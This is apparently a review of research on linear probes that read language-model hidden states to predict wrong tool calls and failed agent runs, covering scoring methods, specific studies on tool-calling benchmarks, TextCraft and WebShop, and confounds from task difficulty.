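# Predicting when a language-model agent will fail from its hidden states

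## Agents, hidden states and how a failure forecast is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly writes text, issues an action and reads the result until it stops or reaches a limit. People use these agents to repair software, shop on websites and operate other programs. They often fail. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues reported failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for seven agent frameworks, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). A failed attempt can use as much computing time as a successful one, and the person running the agent usually learns that it failed only at the end.

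Some researchers therefore try to forecast the failure while the agent is still working. One way is to use the model's hidden states, the thousands of numbers it computes for each word it processes, which never appear in its output. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to come before a failure.

Experiments with such probes multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and their results disagree. A probe may detect only that a task is hard, when its user wants to know whether a particular attempt will fail. The agent's stated confidence, or the probabilities the model assigns to its output, might predict failure as well with less effort. A probe fitted on one set of tasks may fail on another set or with another model. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the forecasts.

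### One run and three things to forecast

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that misreads dates. It lists the files, opens the right one, rewrites a line and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it edits again, and after nine cycles it reports that it has finished. The whole attempt is a run, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout. Each cycle of writing, acting and receiving a result is a turn, which some papers call a step or a round. Real runs are often longer. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) collected 22,714 runs on real code repositories, with a median of 52 turns and two edits.

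The prefix is the part of a run that has happened by the time of the forecast, and a valid forecast uses nothing else. A forecaster can therefore predict failure after five turns, but not after a quarter of the run, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends.

An agent usually acts through a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments for outside software to execute. The earliest useful moment in the example is after the agent writes the call and before the software executes it. If the agent writes an edit command with a valid but wrong line number, the software will accept it, and a log may never record an error. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses probes before execution to read the model's internal numbers at the end of the finished call and estimate whether the call is wrong.

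A forecast can also target an error some turns away. Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests a given number of turns later, after edits the agent had not yet written. The probes predicted this better than chance up to roughly 25 turns ahead. The most distant target is the final outcome. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the first turns whether the whole run will fail, so that they can stop runs they expect to fail and save the rest of the computation.

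These targets differ in difficulty. The text of a call already determines whether the call is right, but the outcome of a run depends on later events and partly on chance, since the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state, the activation or the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds an update to it, and the list after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. In the two models that Silva and colleagues studied, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The median run in their data has 36,000 tokens, which would produce about 1.4 million hidden states in a model with 40 layers.

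The usual probe turns one of these lists into a probability with logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. Adding b gives z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. Before training, researchers usually rescale each number in h to the same spread. They also usually penalize large weights, because a probe may have 2,048 or more weights but only a few hundred training examples.

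The classifier is kept simple because a large neural network might work out the answer from partial information in the hidden state. If a weighted sum is enough, the information must already have been there in a fairly plain form. As a check, Silva and colleagues retrained their probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the scores dropped to the level of guessing.

The labels come from outside the model. Yeats and colleagues ran each tool call through the automatic checker of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The checker classifies a call as correct or as one of six kinds of error. Silva and colleagues restored the program as it stood after every edit and ran its tests. Ruan and colleagues took each run's success or failure from the game or simulated shop. These methods don't require a human to read transcripts, but any mistake in the benchmark's grading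 carries over into the labels.

The researcher then has to choose which of the million lists to read. Many experiments use the last token of the call or of the turn, because a language model processes text from left to right and the last token's hidden state can draw on everything before it. The best results tend to come from layers in the middle of the stack or somewhat later. Silva and colleagues found that the signal was weakest at the first layer, peaked in the middle and fell slightly at the end, possibly because the last layers specialize in picking the next token. Trying every layer and reporting the best one slightly overstates the probe's performance, unless the researcher chooses the layer on separate data.

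All runs of a task must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Ruan and colleagues had an agent attempt each of 100 crafting tasks eight times. If six failed runs of one task were used for training and the other two for testing, the probe could get those two right merely by recognizing the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could identify the code repository from hidden states almost without error. Researchers therefore divide the tasks into, for example, five groups, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every run has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on that task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly keeps all the hidden states of a question in the same fold, because states from one chain of reasoning strongly resemble each other.

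### AUROC and the other scores

The most common score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

| Run | Task | Outcome | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | success | 0.20 |
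| B | 1 | success | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | failure | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | success | 0.70 |
| E | 2 | failure | 0.80 |
| F | 2 | failure | 0.60 |

Pairing each of the three failures with each of the three successes gives nine pairs. Of the failed runs, C outranks only A, E outranks all three successes, and F outranks A and B but not D. The failure ranks higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. This is a pooled AUROC because it is computed over runs of different tasks.

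Within-task AUROC counts only the pairs in which both runs attempted the same task with the same model. Here there are four such pairs (C against A, C against B, E against D and F against D). The probe ranks two of them correctly, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. All of its apparent skill came from giving task 2 higher scores than task 1, so a good pooled AUROC may reflect only the difficulty of the tasks. Within-task AUROC leaves out any task that the agent always solves or always fails, because such a task provides no pairs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined one model's ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks, only 203 tasks had both successes and failures.

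AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six numbers in the table by ten would leave it unchanged, although the probe would then give its riskiest run only an 8% chance of failure. The probabilities would no longer be calibrated, meaning that they would not match actual frequencies. When forecasts are calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Real forecasts can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it could answer a question, then tested it on arithmetic. The ranking was very good, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the probabilities were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.194, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. After training that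 included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042.

Anyone who stops runs early also needs to know how many successful runs they will lose. Success recall is the share of would-be successes that the monitor lets finish. A monitor that stopped every run in the table with a risk above 0.5 would end D, E and F. That would cut short two failures and one of the three successes, for a success recall of two in three.

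The literature also mixes up transfer and replication. Transfer means using a trained probe, unchanged, on new tasks or on another model's runs. Silva and colleagues did this when they applied probes from one coding benchmark to another. Replication means training a new probe by the same recipe on another model. Ruan and colleagues describe transfer across their three models and two environments, but they trained new probes for each combination, so their result is replication. Replication is the weaker result because it supports the recipe but still requires a user to collect labelled runs every time. Transfer between models is difficult because there is no reason to expect the five-hundredth number in one model's hidden state to play the same role in another's.

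### Two cheaper rivals

A probe requires labelled runs and access to the model's internals. It should therefore beat signals that require neither.

One alternative to hidden states is verbalized confidence, in which the model is asked how likely it is to be right and answers with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This works on any model, whereas most deployed models hide their token probabilities and leave users with little else to go on (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, reports that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Stated confidence also carried information about answer quality beyond the token probabilities. These results come from question answering, without a long run of actions, and agents tend to overstate their chances of success.

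The other rival is token probability. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and a low average over a tool call may signal trouble. These probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses several such signals, including the margin between the first tokens of the two most likely tools, which the model computes anyway. But Azaria and Mitchell (2023) observed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that the probability of a sentence depends not only on whether it is correct but also on its length and how common its words are. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found their probabilities poorly calibrated on question answering. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found large models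 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the options had letters and the model could see them all.

### From true statements to forecasts

Work on predicting a model's reliability from its internals developed in question answering. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, added an output to their models and trained it to give the probability that the model knew the answer to a question. It did well on new trivia questions (AUROC 0.864) and much worse on predicting the last word of a passage (0.606) or on school mathematics (0.624). Because the output might measure how hard a question is for anyone, they compared two models of equal size with different training data. Each gave slightly higher scores, by about six percentage points, to the questions that only it could answer. Azaria and Mitchell then trained a small neural network on hidden states to separate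 true from false statements. They always tested it on a topic it had not seen, and it reached average accuracies of 71% to 83%. Asking the model directly, with a few examples, gave at most 56%. Researchers at the time believed that a model has some internal notion of truth even when it writes a falsehood. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, partly supported this belief. Reading the hidden state at the exact words of the answer, instead of at the end of the text, raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for one model on trivia. But a probe trained on one kind of task rarely did better on another than the model's output probabilities did, and they concluded that models have several separate, skill-specific signals of truth.

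In 2025, research turned to predicting what a model will do before it answers. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether the model would refuse, break the required format, or pick a certain option after a paragraph of reasoning. On 27 classification datasets, their probes made much of the reasoning unnecessary and cut computation by 65% on average. The probes were close to random at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, and Ashok and May suggested that a probe cannot find knowledge that the model lacks. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with open-ended questions. Their probes predicted correct answers on trivia and carried over to questions about cities and birth years, where they beat verbalized confidence, but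 were near chance on school mathematics. The question format may explain part of the difference between the studies, since a lucky guess among a few options is labeled correct even if the model doesn't know the answer. On the trivia questions, however, a classifier that saw only the question text did slightly better than the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied the method to programming. It reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, before the first token, whether a program will pass its tests, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. All this work concerns single answers. An agent's hidden state changes with every file it opens and every error message it receives, so these results justified trying probes on agents but did not guarantee that they would work.

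### What access to the weights allows

A probe needs the model's hidden states, and computing them requires the model's weights, or parameters. The developers of the strongest agents keep their weights private. They can probe their own models, as Kadavath and colleagues did at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter model, but other researchers work with open models, mostly small ones. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Yeats and colleagues used 18 models with 1 to 70 billion, and Silva and colleagues used two that they call medium-sized. These open models are all well behind the best agents of late 2026.

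Collecting hidden states is laborious even with access to the weights. Yeats and colleagues generated the calls with fast serving software that did not provide the middle layers' hidden states, so they then ran the finished text through a slower version of each model. Published collections of runs seldom help, because most come from models whose weights are not public. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had to reuse the runs of Silva and colleagues. For one of the two models, they lacked the memory to process runs longer than 16,000 tokens, and leaving these out reduced the number of tasks with mixed outcomes from 203 to 142.

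It is unclear whether results from small models carry over to strong ones, and the evidence is mixed. Two of these studies found that probes work better on larger models. Yeats and colleagues measured an average AUROC gain of about 0.06 for models of 70 billion parameters over those of about 8 billion, and Ashok and May saw the same trend. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 agents, using predictors that watch only visible behaviour, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest agent and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The probe studies scored single calls or answers pooled over many tasks, while the 17-agent comparison scored whole runs of the same task. A larger model may well hold a clearer signal about the call it has just written, while its rarer failures over a long run become harder to predict.

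## Detecting wrong tool calls before they are executed

Catching a wrong tool call before it runs prevents it from changing files or sending messages, and the model can try again. The calls are also easy to label, because a program can compare each one with a reference answer without waiting for the agent's run to end.

### Eighteen models on one benchmark

The broadest experiment of this kind is by Yeats and colleagues, who gave 18 open models the same 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each request comes with descriptions of the available tools, and the model must answer with a call. In 400 requests the model sees one Python function, in 200 it must choose among several, and in the other 150 it sees a single Java or JavaScript function.

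The leaderboard's checker has seven categories. In the example for each, a model can call book_table, which takes a restaurant's name, a whole number of people and a time, and the user wants a table for four at Luigi's at 7 pm. The last column gives the number of Qwen3-8B's 750 answers in each category.

| Outcome | Example | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Luigi's, 4, 19:00 | 666 |
| Incorrect value | The time is 17:00 | 41 |
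| Type error | The number of people is the word "four" | 31 |
| Unnecessary call | The user only asks what "al fresco" means, and the model books a table | 7 |
| Invented name | The model calls reserve_seat, which doesn't exist, or adds a made-up "smoking" argument | 3 |
| Missing parameter | The call has no time | 1 |
| Syntax error | The closing bracket is missing, so the software cannot read the call | 1 |

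According to *Live API-Bench* (2025), the leaderboard's script runs its checks in a fixed order and labels each incorrect call with the first check it fails. The script therefore never checks the values in a call to an invented tool, and it applies the "incorrect value" label only to calls that passed every earlier check.

Wrong values also most need a detector, because software accepts them, as it did the wrong line number in the earlier example. A developer can restrict the model's output so that it always fits the required format, but 17:00 fits as well as 19:00. This matters more as models improve. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, examined the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the tool's format. The rest were well-formed but had wrong values.

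Yeats and colleagues merged the six kinds of error into one class, "wrong". They took the hidden state at the last token of each call after every fifth layer (5, 10, 15 and so on) and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each of these layers. They trained each probe on 70% of the calls and tested it on the other 30%, with the same proportion of wrong calls in both parts. They left out models that got about 80% or less of their calls right, so the probe results cover 14 models: nine with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one with 14 billion and four with 70 billion.

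Most of these models reached an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Scores peaked in the middle to late layers, and the largest models scored about 0.06 higher. To check whether larger models have better probes only because they make better calls, Yeats and colleagues compared tool-calling accuracy with AUROC. Among the nine small models, accuracy explained almost none of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.005). But these models all got between 83.6% and 88.8% of their calls right, and such a narrow range could hide a real relationship. CoALM-70B is better evidence that accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because it got about 85% right, no better than the small models, while its probes scored about 0.08 higher. The same was true of the 14-billion-parameter phi-4.

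The scores for individual models are imprecise. Qwen3-8B made 84 wrong calls, so about 25 of them were in its test set. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 measured on 25 wrong and 200 correct calls has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gap between small and large models. That gap is an average over several models and is probably real, but the ranking of individual models is unreliable.

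Even with an AUROC above 0.80, the probes raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes on 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of correct calls, and those on small models flagged 50% to 60%. Llama-3.3-70B got 10.5% of its calls wrong. In 1,000 calls at that error rate, a probe on a large model would flag about 95 of the 105 wrong calls and about 300 correct ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if each alarm only makes the model write the call again, but it would be tiresome for a person who has to review the alarms.

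Training a model specifically for tool use seems to make it harder to probe. Among the small models, probes scored about 0.05 higher on those with general training than on those with tool training. Yeats and colleagues also compared two models built on the same base. Probes reached 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had general training, and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, which had tool training. Tool training may not explain all of this gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 53% of its calls right, and 37% of all its calls were type errors, so a probe could do well on it by recognizing that one recurring mistake.

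### Errors that were missing from the training data

A useful probe has to catch kinds of error that were absent from its training data, because nobody can list every mistake an agent will make. Yeats and colleagues tested this by dividing the six error types into two groups. Group A contained incorrect values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and group B contained unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors. They trained probes on one group and tested them on the other, using half of the correct calls for training and the other half for testing.

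For many models the AUROC stayed above 0.75 in both directions, and the largest models scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the small ones. The pattern was similar under a different grouping, with incorrect values, unnecessary calls and invented names on one side. Yeats and colleagues concluded that the probes detect general features of a correct or incorrect call.

The counts in the table narrow this conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, 41 of the 43 errors in group A are incorrect values, and 31 of the 41 in group B are type errors. The second grouping also separates these two kinds. So the experiment mostly shows that a probe trained on wrong values can detect wrong types, and vice versa, and both are errors in filling in an argument. With only three invented names and seven unnecessary calls, it can show little about the other kinds of error.

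A probe could also transfer from one kind of error to another without any general representation of correctness, if some requests tend to provoke every kind of error and the probe recognizes those requests.

### An earlier detector that used only the last layer

Yeats and colleagues built on *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026). Healy's group, at Amazon, took example conversations from a public dataset, removed the tool call from each and asked a model to write the missing call. They counted the new call as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the original.

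Healy and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect wrong tool calls from the hidden states of the model's last layer. Its input joined three vectors: the hidden state at the start of the tool's name, the average hidden state over the arguments, and the hidden state at the closing bracket. Accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4% across their three models.

Accuracy is hard to interpret when most tool calls are correct, because a rule that never raises an alarm can also score well. Healy and colleagues report class counts, so their results can be compared with that rule.

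| Model | Accuracy of never raising an alarm | Accuracy of the probe | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 34% |

The best result is on GPT-OSS-20B, where the probe is ten points more accurate than flagging no calls, but it misses almost half of the wrong calls. On Qwen-7B the probe catches 62% of the wrong calls but is less accurate than flagging none. These figures may be too high, because some of the scored calls may come from the training data. For the first two models, the class counts add up to 2,411, which is the number of calls collected for training, tuning and testing together.

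Healy and colleagues also asked each model the same question three times and checked whether the calls agreed. This method was about 94% accurate, and nearly all the calls it flagged were wrong. It caught more of the wrong calls than the probe did for GPT-OSS-20B (79%) and Llama (73%), but only 45% for Qwen. The two methods' accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because those for Llama imply that about 24% of calls were wrong in this test, whereas 43% were wrong in the calls used for the probe. The probe needs less computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed, while the other method has to generate repeated calls.

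An additional test on Qwen-7B compared ten ways of combining the hidden states of different tokens. All ten gave an AUROC of about 0.72, so the choice of tokens hardly mattered. The choice of layer probably mattered more, because Yeats and colleagues got their best scores from layers before the last one, and Healy and colleagues used only the last.

### From a score to a decision

A score alone doesn't determine whether to run the call. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making this decision, called model-internal confidence estimators (MICE). It measures how early in the model's layers the final call emerges, rather than applying a probe directly to the hidden states. The theory is that calls formed gradually deserve more trust than calls that change sharply in the last few layers.

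The model first writes its call in the normal way. MICE then takes the hidden states after each earlier layer and multiplies them by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every possible token. The highest-scoring token at each position gives a preliminary version of the call for that layer. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, a user asks about the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days. At layer 15 of Llama 3, the preliminary text is gibberish. By layer 25 it contains "weather" and "Sydney" among stray tokens. At layer 31 it is close to a call, and at layer 32, the last, it is the finished call.

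MICE next uses a separate language model to score how similar each preliminary version is to the final call, which gives 31 scores for a model with 32 layers. It also computes the raw confidence, which is the product of the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the tokens of the call, excluding fixed formatting. A classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results are averaged), turns these 32 numbers into a probability that the call is correct.

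The rule for using this probability follows from the value of each possible result. Let a correct call that the agent runs be worth 1 and a call that it doesn't run be worth 0. Let fp, for "false positive", be the negative value of running a wrong call. If the call is correct with probability p, running it has the expected value

p·1 + (1 − p)·fp

The agent should run the call when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 − fp) > −fp. Since fp is negative, 1 − fp is positive, and dividing by it leaves

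p > fp/(fp − 1)

If a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a correct call does good, fp is −9 and the threshold is −9/−10, or 0.9. A call with an 80% chance of being correct then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the agent should not run it, even though it is probably correct. At 95% the expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the agent should run it. If a wrong call does only as much harm as a correct call does good, the threshold is 0.5.

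The rule gives good decisions only if the probabilities are calibrated. Subramani and colleagues therefore reported the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. They also introduced expected tool-calling utility, the average value per call when an agent follows the rule. They tested three Llama models on a dataset of requests for 50 APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service), with 1,500 calls for training and 750 for the final test. The table has the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and its last column averages the utility over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

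| Estimator | Calibration error | Utility at fp = −1/9 | Utility at fp = −1 | Utility at fp = −9 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| Raw confidence, corrected | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
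| MICE, random forest, unseen API | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.011 | −0.016 | 0.096 |

The method in the second row needs no information from the earlier layers. Subramani and colleagues sorted the training calls into 25 bins by raw confidence and replaced each confidence with the share of calls in its bin that were correct. This removed most of the calibration error. MICE was no better calibrated, but it was better at telling correct calls from wrong ones at the medium and high risk levels.

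Even so, at high risk the best version of MICE reached a utility of only 0.024, slightly above the 0 an agent gets by never running a call. Most of the improvement over the raw confidence, which lost 0.323 per call, came from declining to act, partly because the underlying model was weak. The figure of 0.356 in the low-risk column is what an agent would get by running every call if 42% were correct.

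How much the earlier layers contribute depends on the classifier. Logistic regression had an average utility of 0.120 with the raw confidence alone and 0.125 with the 31 similarity scores added. The random forest gained more from the scores, reaching 0.129 with them alone and 0.144 with all the features.

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on new APIs by training it on 49 of the 50 APIs, scoring it on the one left out, and repeating this for all 50. Its performance dropped to the level of the corrected raw confidence, with no statistically significant difference between them. The comparison is a little unfair to MICE, because the corrected confidence had training data from all 50 APIs. Still, the benefit of looking inside the model over using corrected raw confidence largely disappeared on unfamiliar APIs.

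### Error detection and foresight

Yeats, Healy, Subramani and their colleagues all applied their classifiers to calls that the model had already finished, so the wrong value was already in the text. Their prompts were also short, and in the Berkeley tests the model answers one request with no history of earlier actions. Yeats and colleagues warn that results may differ with long contexts, conversations over several turns and ambiguous tool descriptions. These experiments cover error detection before execution, and they don't show whether a probe can forecast how a whole run will end.

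A method that reads only the text may also catch an error that already appears there. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tried to detect arguments that the user never supplied, such as an invented flight date. On new tasks similar to the training data, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.782. A second language model of about the same size, trained to judge the written conversation and call, reached 0.915. They got the best result, 0.966, by training an add-on that processes the call inside the agent's own model as the model writes it. They describe its signal as "reactive, not prescient" because the warning appeared only as the model wrote the name of the invented argument.

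Token probabilities are another alternative that takes little compute, but Yeats and colleagues didn't compare their probes with them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tests them on the same leaderboard, though mostly with other models. Averaged over eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, the probability of the whole call gave an AUROC of 0.77 on requests with one Python function and 0.76 on requests with several to choose from. Drawing ten extra answers and measuring how much they differed did slightly worse. The length of the call, which Ye and colleagues included as a check, gave 0.56 and 0.58.

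Ye and colleagues explain that the extra answers add so little because models assign an average probability of 0.97 to each token of a call, compared with 0.71 in answers to general questions, so repeated attempts tend to produce the same call. Healy and colleagues nevertheless got strong results from asking three times, possibly because the two groups used different requests and models. Token probability is a modest but useful signal. On requests that needed several calls with several tools available, an agent that declined the 30% of calls with the lowest scores would have raised its accuracy from 79% to 86%. The probes of Yeats and colleagues appear to do better than 0.77, but the 0.77 figure covers only Python, and the Java and JavaScript requests may have made their task easier.

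In several models, a probe can predict from the prompt, before any call is written, whether the model will use a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for predicting whether a request needs a tool. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) predicted unnecessary and omitted calls from the last token of the prompt, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on six models. They could detect wrong arguments only after the call was finished, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

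Yu and colleagues predicted wrong arguments earlier, with a probe on the hidden state just before the model writes each value. On calls to cloud-networking services, the probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for token probability. The probe gives only a few words of warning, because by then the model has already chosen the tool and the argument it is about to fill in.

The results were much weaker when the probe had to look ahead over a whole call inside a longer run. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used agents that take up to eight steps in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. Their probe read the last token before the model started its next call, and they kept all the steps of a task on the same side of the split. In ordinary conditions, without attacks on the agent, they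 found these AUROCs:

| Model | Probe before the call | Entropy of the call's tokens | Disagreement among four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It did best in all three rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant after Bhandari and Lingthep corrected for the number of comparisons. The comparison was also uneven, because the entropy was computed from the finished call and the probe used only the last layer. Still, scores of 0.62 to 0.70 are well below the scores for short, single requests.

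Probes can also lose accuracy on tools that were absent from their training data. When Yu and colleagues applied their probe to another dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.770 on Qwen3-8B and was only 0.711 on Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend training a new probe for every domain. On a new collection of APIs, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's linear probe fell from 0.782 to 0.616 on one model and from 0.833 to 0.514, about the level of guessing, on another. The separate judge's score fell only from 0.915 to 0.884 on the first model, but from 0.903 to 0.630 on the second. In *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026), a probe for detecting wrong tool choices scored 0.97 and 0.98 on an artificial benchmark, but its lead over a simpler measure, based on where the model directs its attention, shrank on a varied set of real tool descriptions. Yeats and colleagues tested new kinds of error, but they did not hold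 out whole tools or programming languages.

### Could the probe be reading how hard the request is?

The tests by Yeats and colleagues do not rule this out, and their accuracy figures suggest a simple way it could happen. Qwen3-8B got 575 of the 600 Python requests right, but only 91 of the 150 Java and JavaScript requests. The Java and JavaScript requests were a fifth of the total and produced 59 of the model's 84 errors.

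A detector could assign a risk of 1 to every Java or JavaScript request and 0 to every Python request, without looking at the call. It would give the high score to 59 of the 84 wrong calls (70%) and 91 of the 666 correct ones (14%). With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.70 − 0.14)/2 = 0.78. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives 0.77. Yeats and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers, over all the requests together. Their probes beat the language detector, by more on the largest models, so they must use something besides the language. But the programming language is only a crude sign of a hard request, and finer signs of difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap.

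According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden states before the model begins its answer can predict how difficult people find the question. Ke and colleagues' results for unnecessary and omitted calls depend entirely on differences between prompts. They had each model answer every prompt eight times, but the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same each time, so a probe that reads it must give all eight attempts the same score, even if some succeed and others fail.

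The very high AUROC that Yu and colleagues report has the same weakness. Their benchmark mixes five levels of difficulty, and one of their models, after basic training, got 85% of the easiest calls right and none of the hardest. A probe could get a high AUROC by recognizing which fields are deeply nested or depend on the result of an earlier call.

However, Yu and colleagues also had a model write several candidate calls for the same request and used the probe to choose one. A probe that measured only the difficulty of the request would not help with this choice. Before any additional training, Qwen3-14B's default call was exactly right 28.3% of the time. Picking the candidate with the best average probe score raised this by 6.1 percentage points, whereas picking by token probability lowered it. The average covers only the fields that a candidate fills in, so part of the gain may come from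 favouring calls that leave out unneeded or doubtful fields. Even so, the probe must be detecting something about the particular call. Yeats and colleagues collected only one call per request from each model, so their data do not allow this comparison.

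## Forecasting failure from the first turns in a crafting game and a web shop

Stopping a failing run early requires a forecast, unlike checking a finished tool call, and the monitor will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan and colleagues trained probes on the first six turns of each run to predict failure, then built a stopping procedure that lets a chosen share of the successful runs finish.

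The agents were three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model attempted 100 tasks in a crafting game eight times each and 200 tasks in a simulated web shop four times each, for 800 runs per model in each environment.

### TextCraft and WebShop

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced the crafting game, TextCraft, a text-only game that uses Minecraft's recipes. The agent receives a target item and a list of crafting commands, and it can fetch a raw material, craft an item or look at its inventory. To make a beehive, for example, it needs planks and honeycomb, and it has to craft the planks first. The recipe lists only "planks", so the agent must also work out that oak planks will do. The command list contains every recipe the agent needs, plus up to ten irrelevant ones. A run succeeds when the target item enters the inventory.

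The number of crafting stages, called the recipe depth, largely determines how hard a task is. An item made directly from raw materials has depth 1, and the beehive has depth 2.

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the other environment from 1.18 million real Amazon products. The agent gets a human-written request, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It types a search, opens products, chooses options such as size or colour, and ends the run by buying something. The reward is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a score for whether it is the right type of product. The sneaker request has four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour and price), so a pair that lacks only the soft sole earns 0.75. Yao and colleagues count a run as a success only if the reward is 1, which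 their best human shoppers achieved about 60% of the time.

Information about a task's difficulty is available to the agent earlier in TextCraft than in WebShop. TextCraft's opening message contains all the recipes. In WebShop the agent must search first, so it finishes its first turn before it sees any products.

### One probe for each turn

Ruan and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token the agent had written after each of the first six turns, and trained a separate logistic regression for each turn to predict whether the run would fail. A hidden state after five turns also reflects the results the agent has received, so weights that work for the first turn may not work for the fifth. They scored each run with a probe that was not trained on that run. They fixed one layer per model: layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, chosen on a separate pilot set of runs, and layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B.

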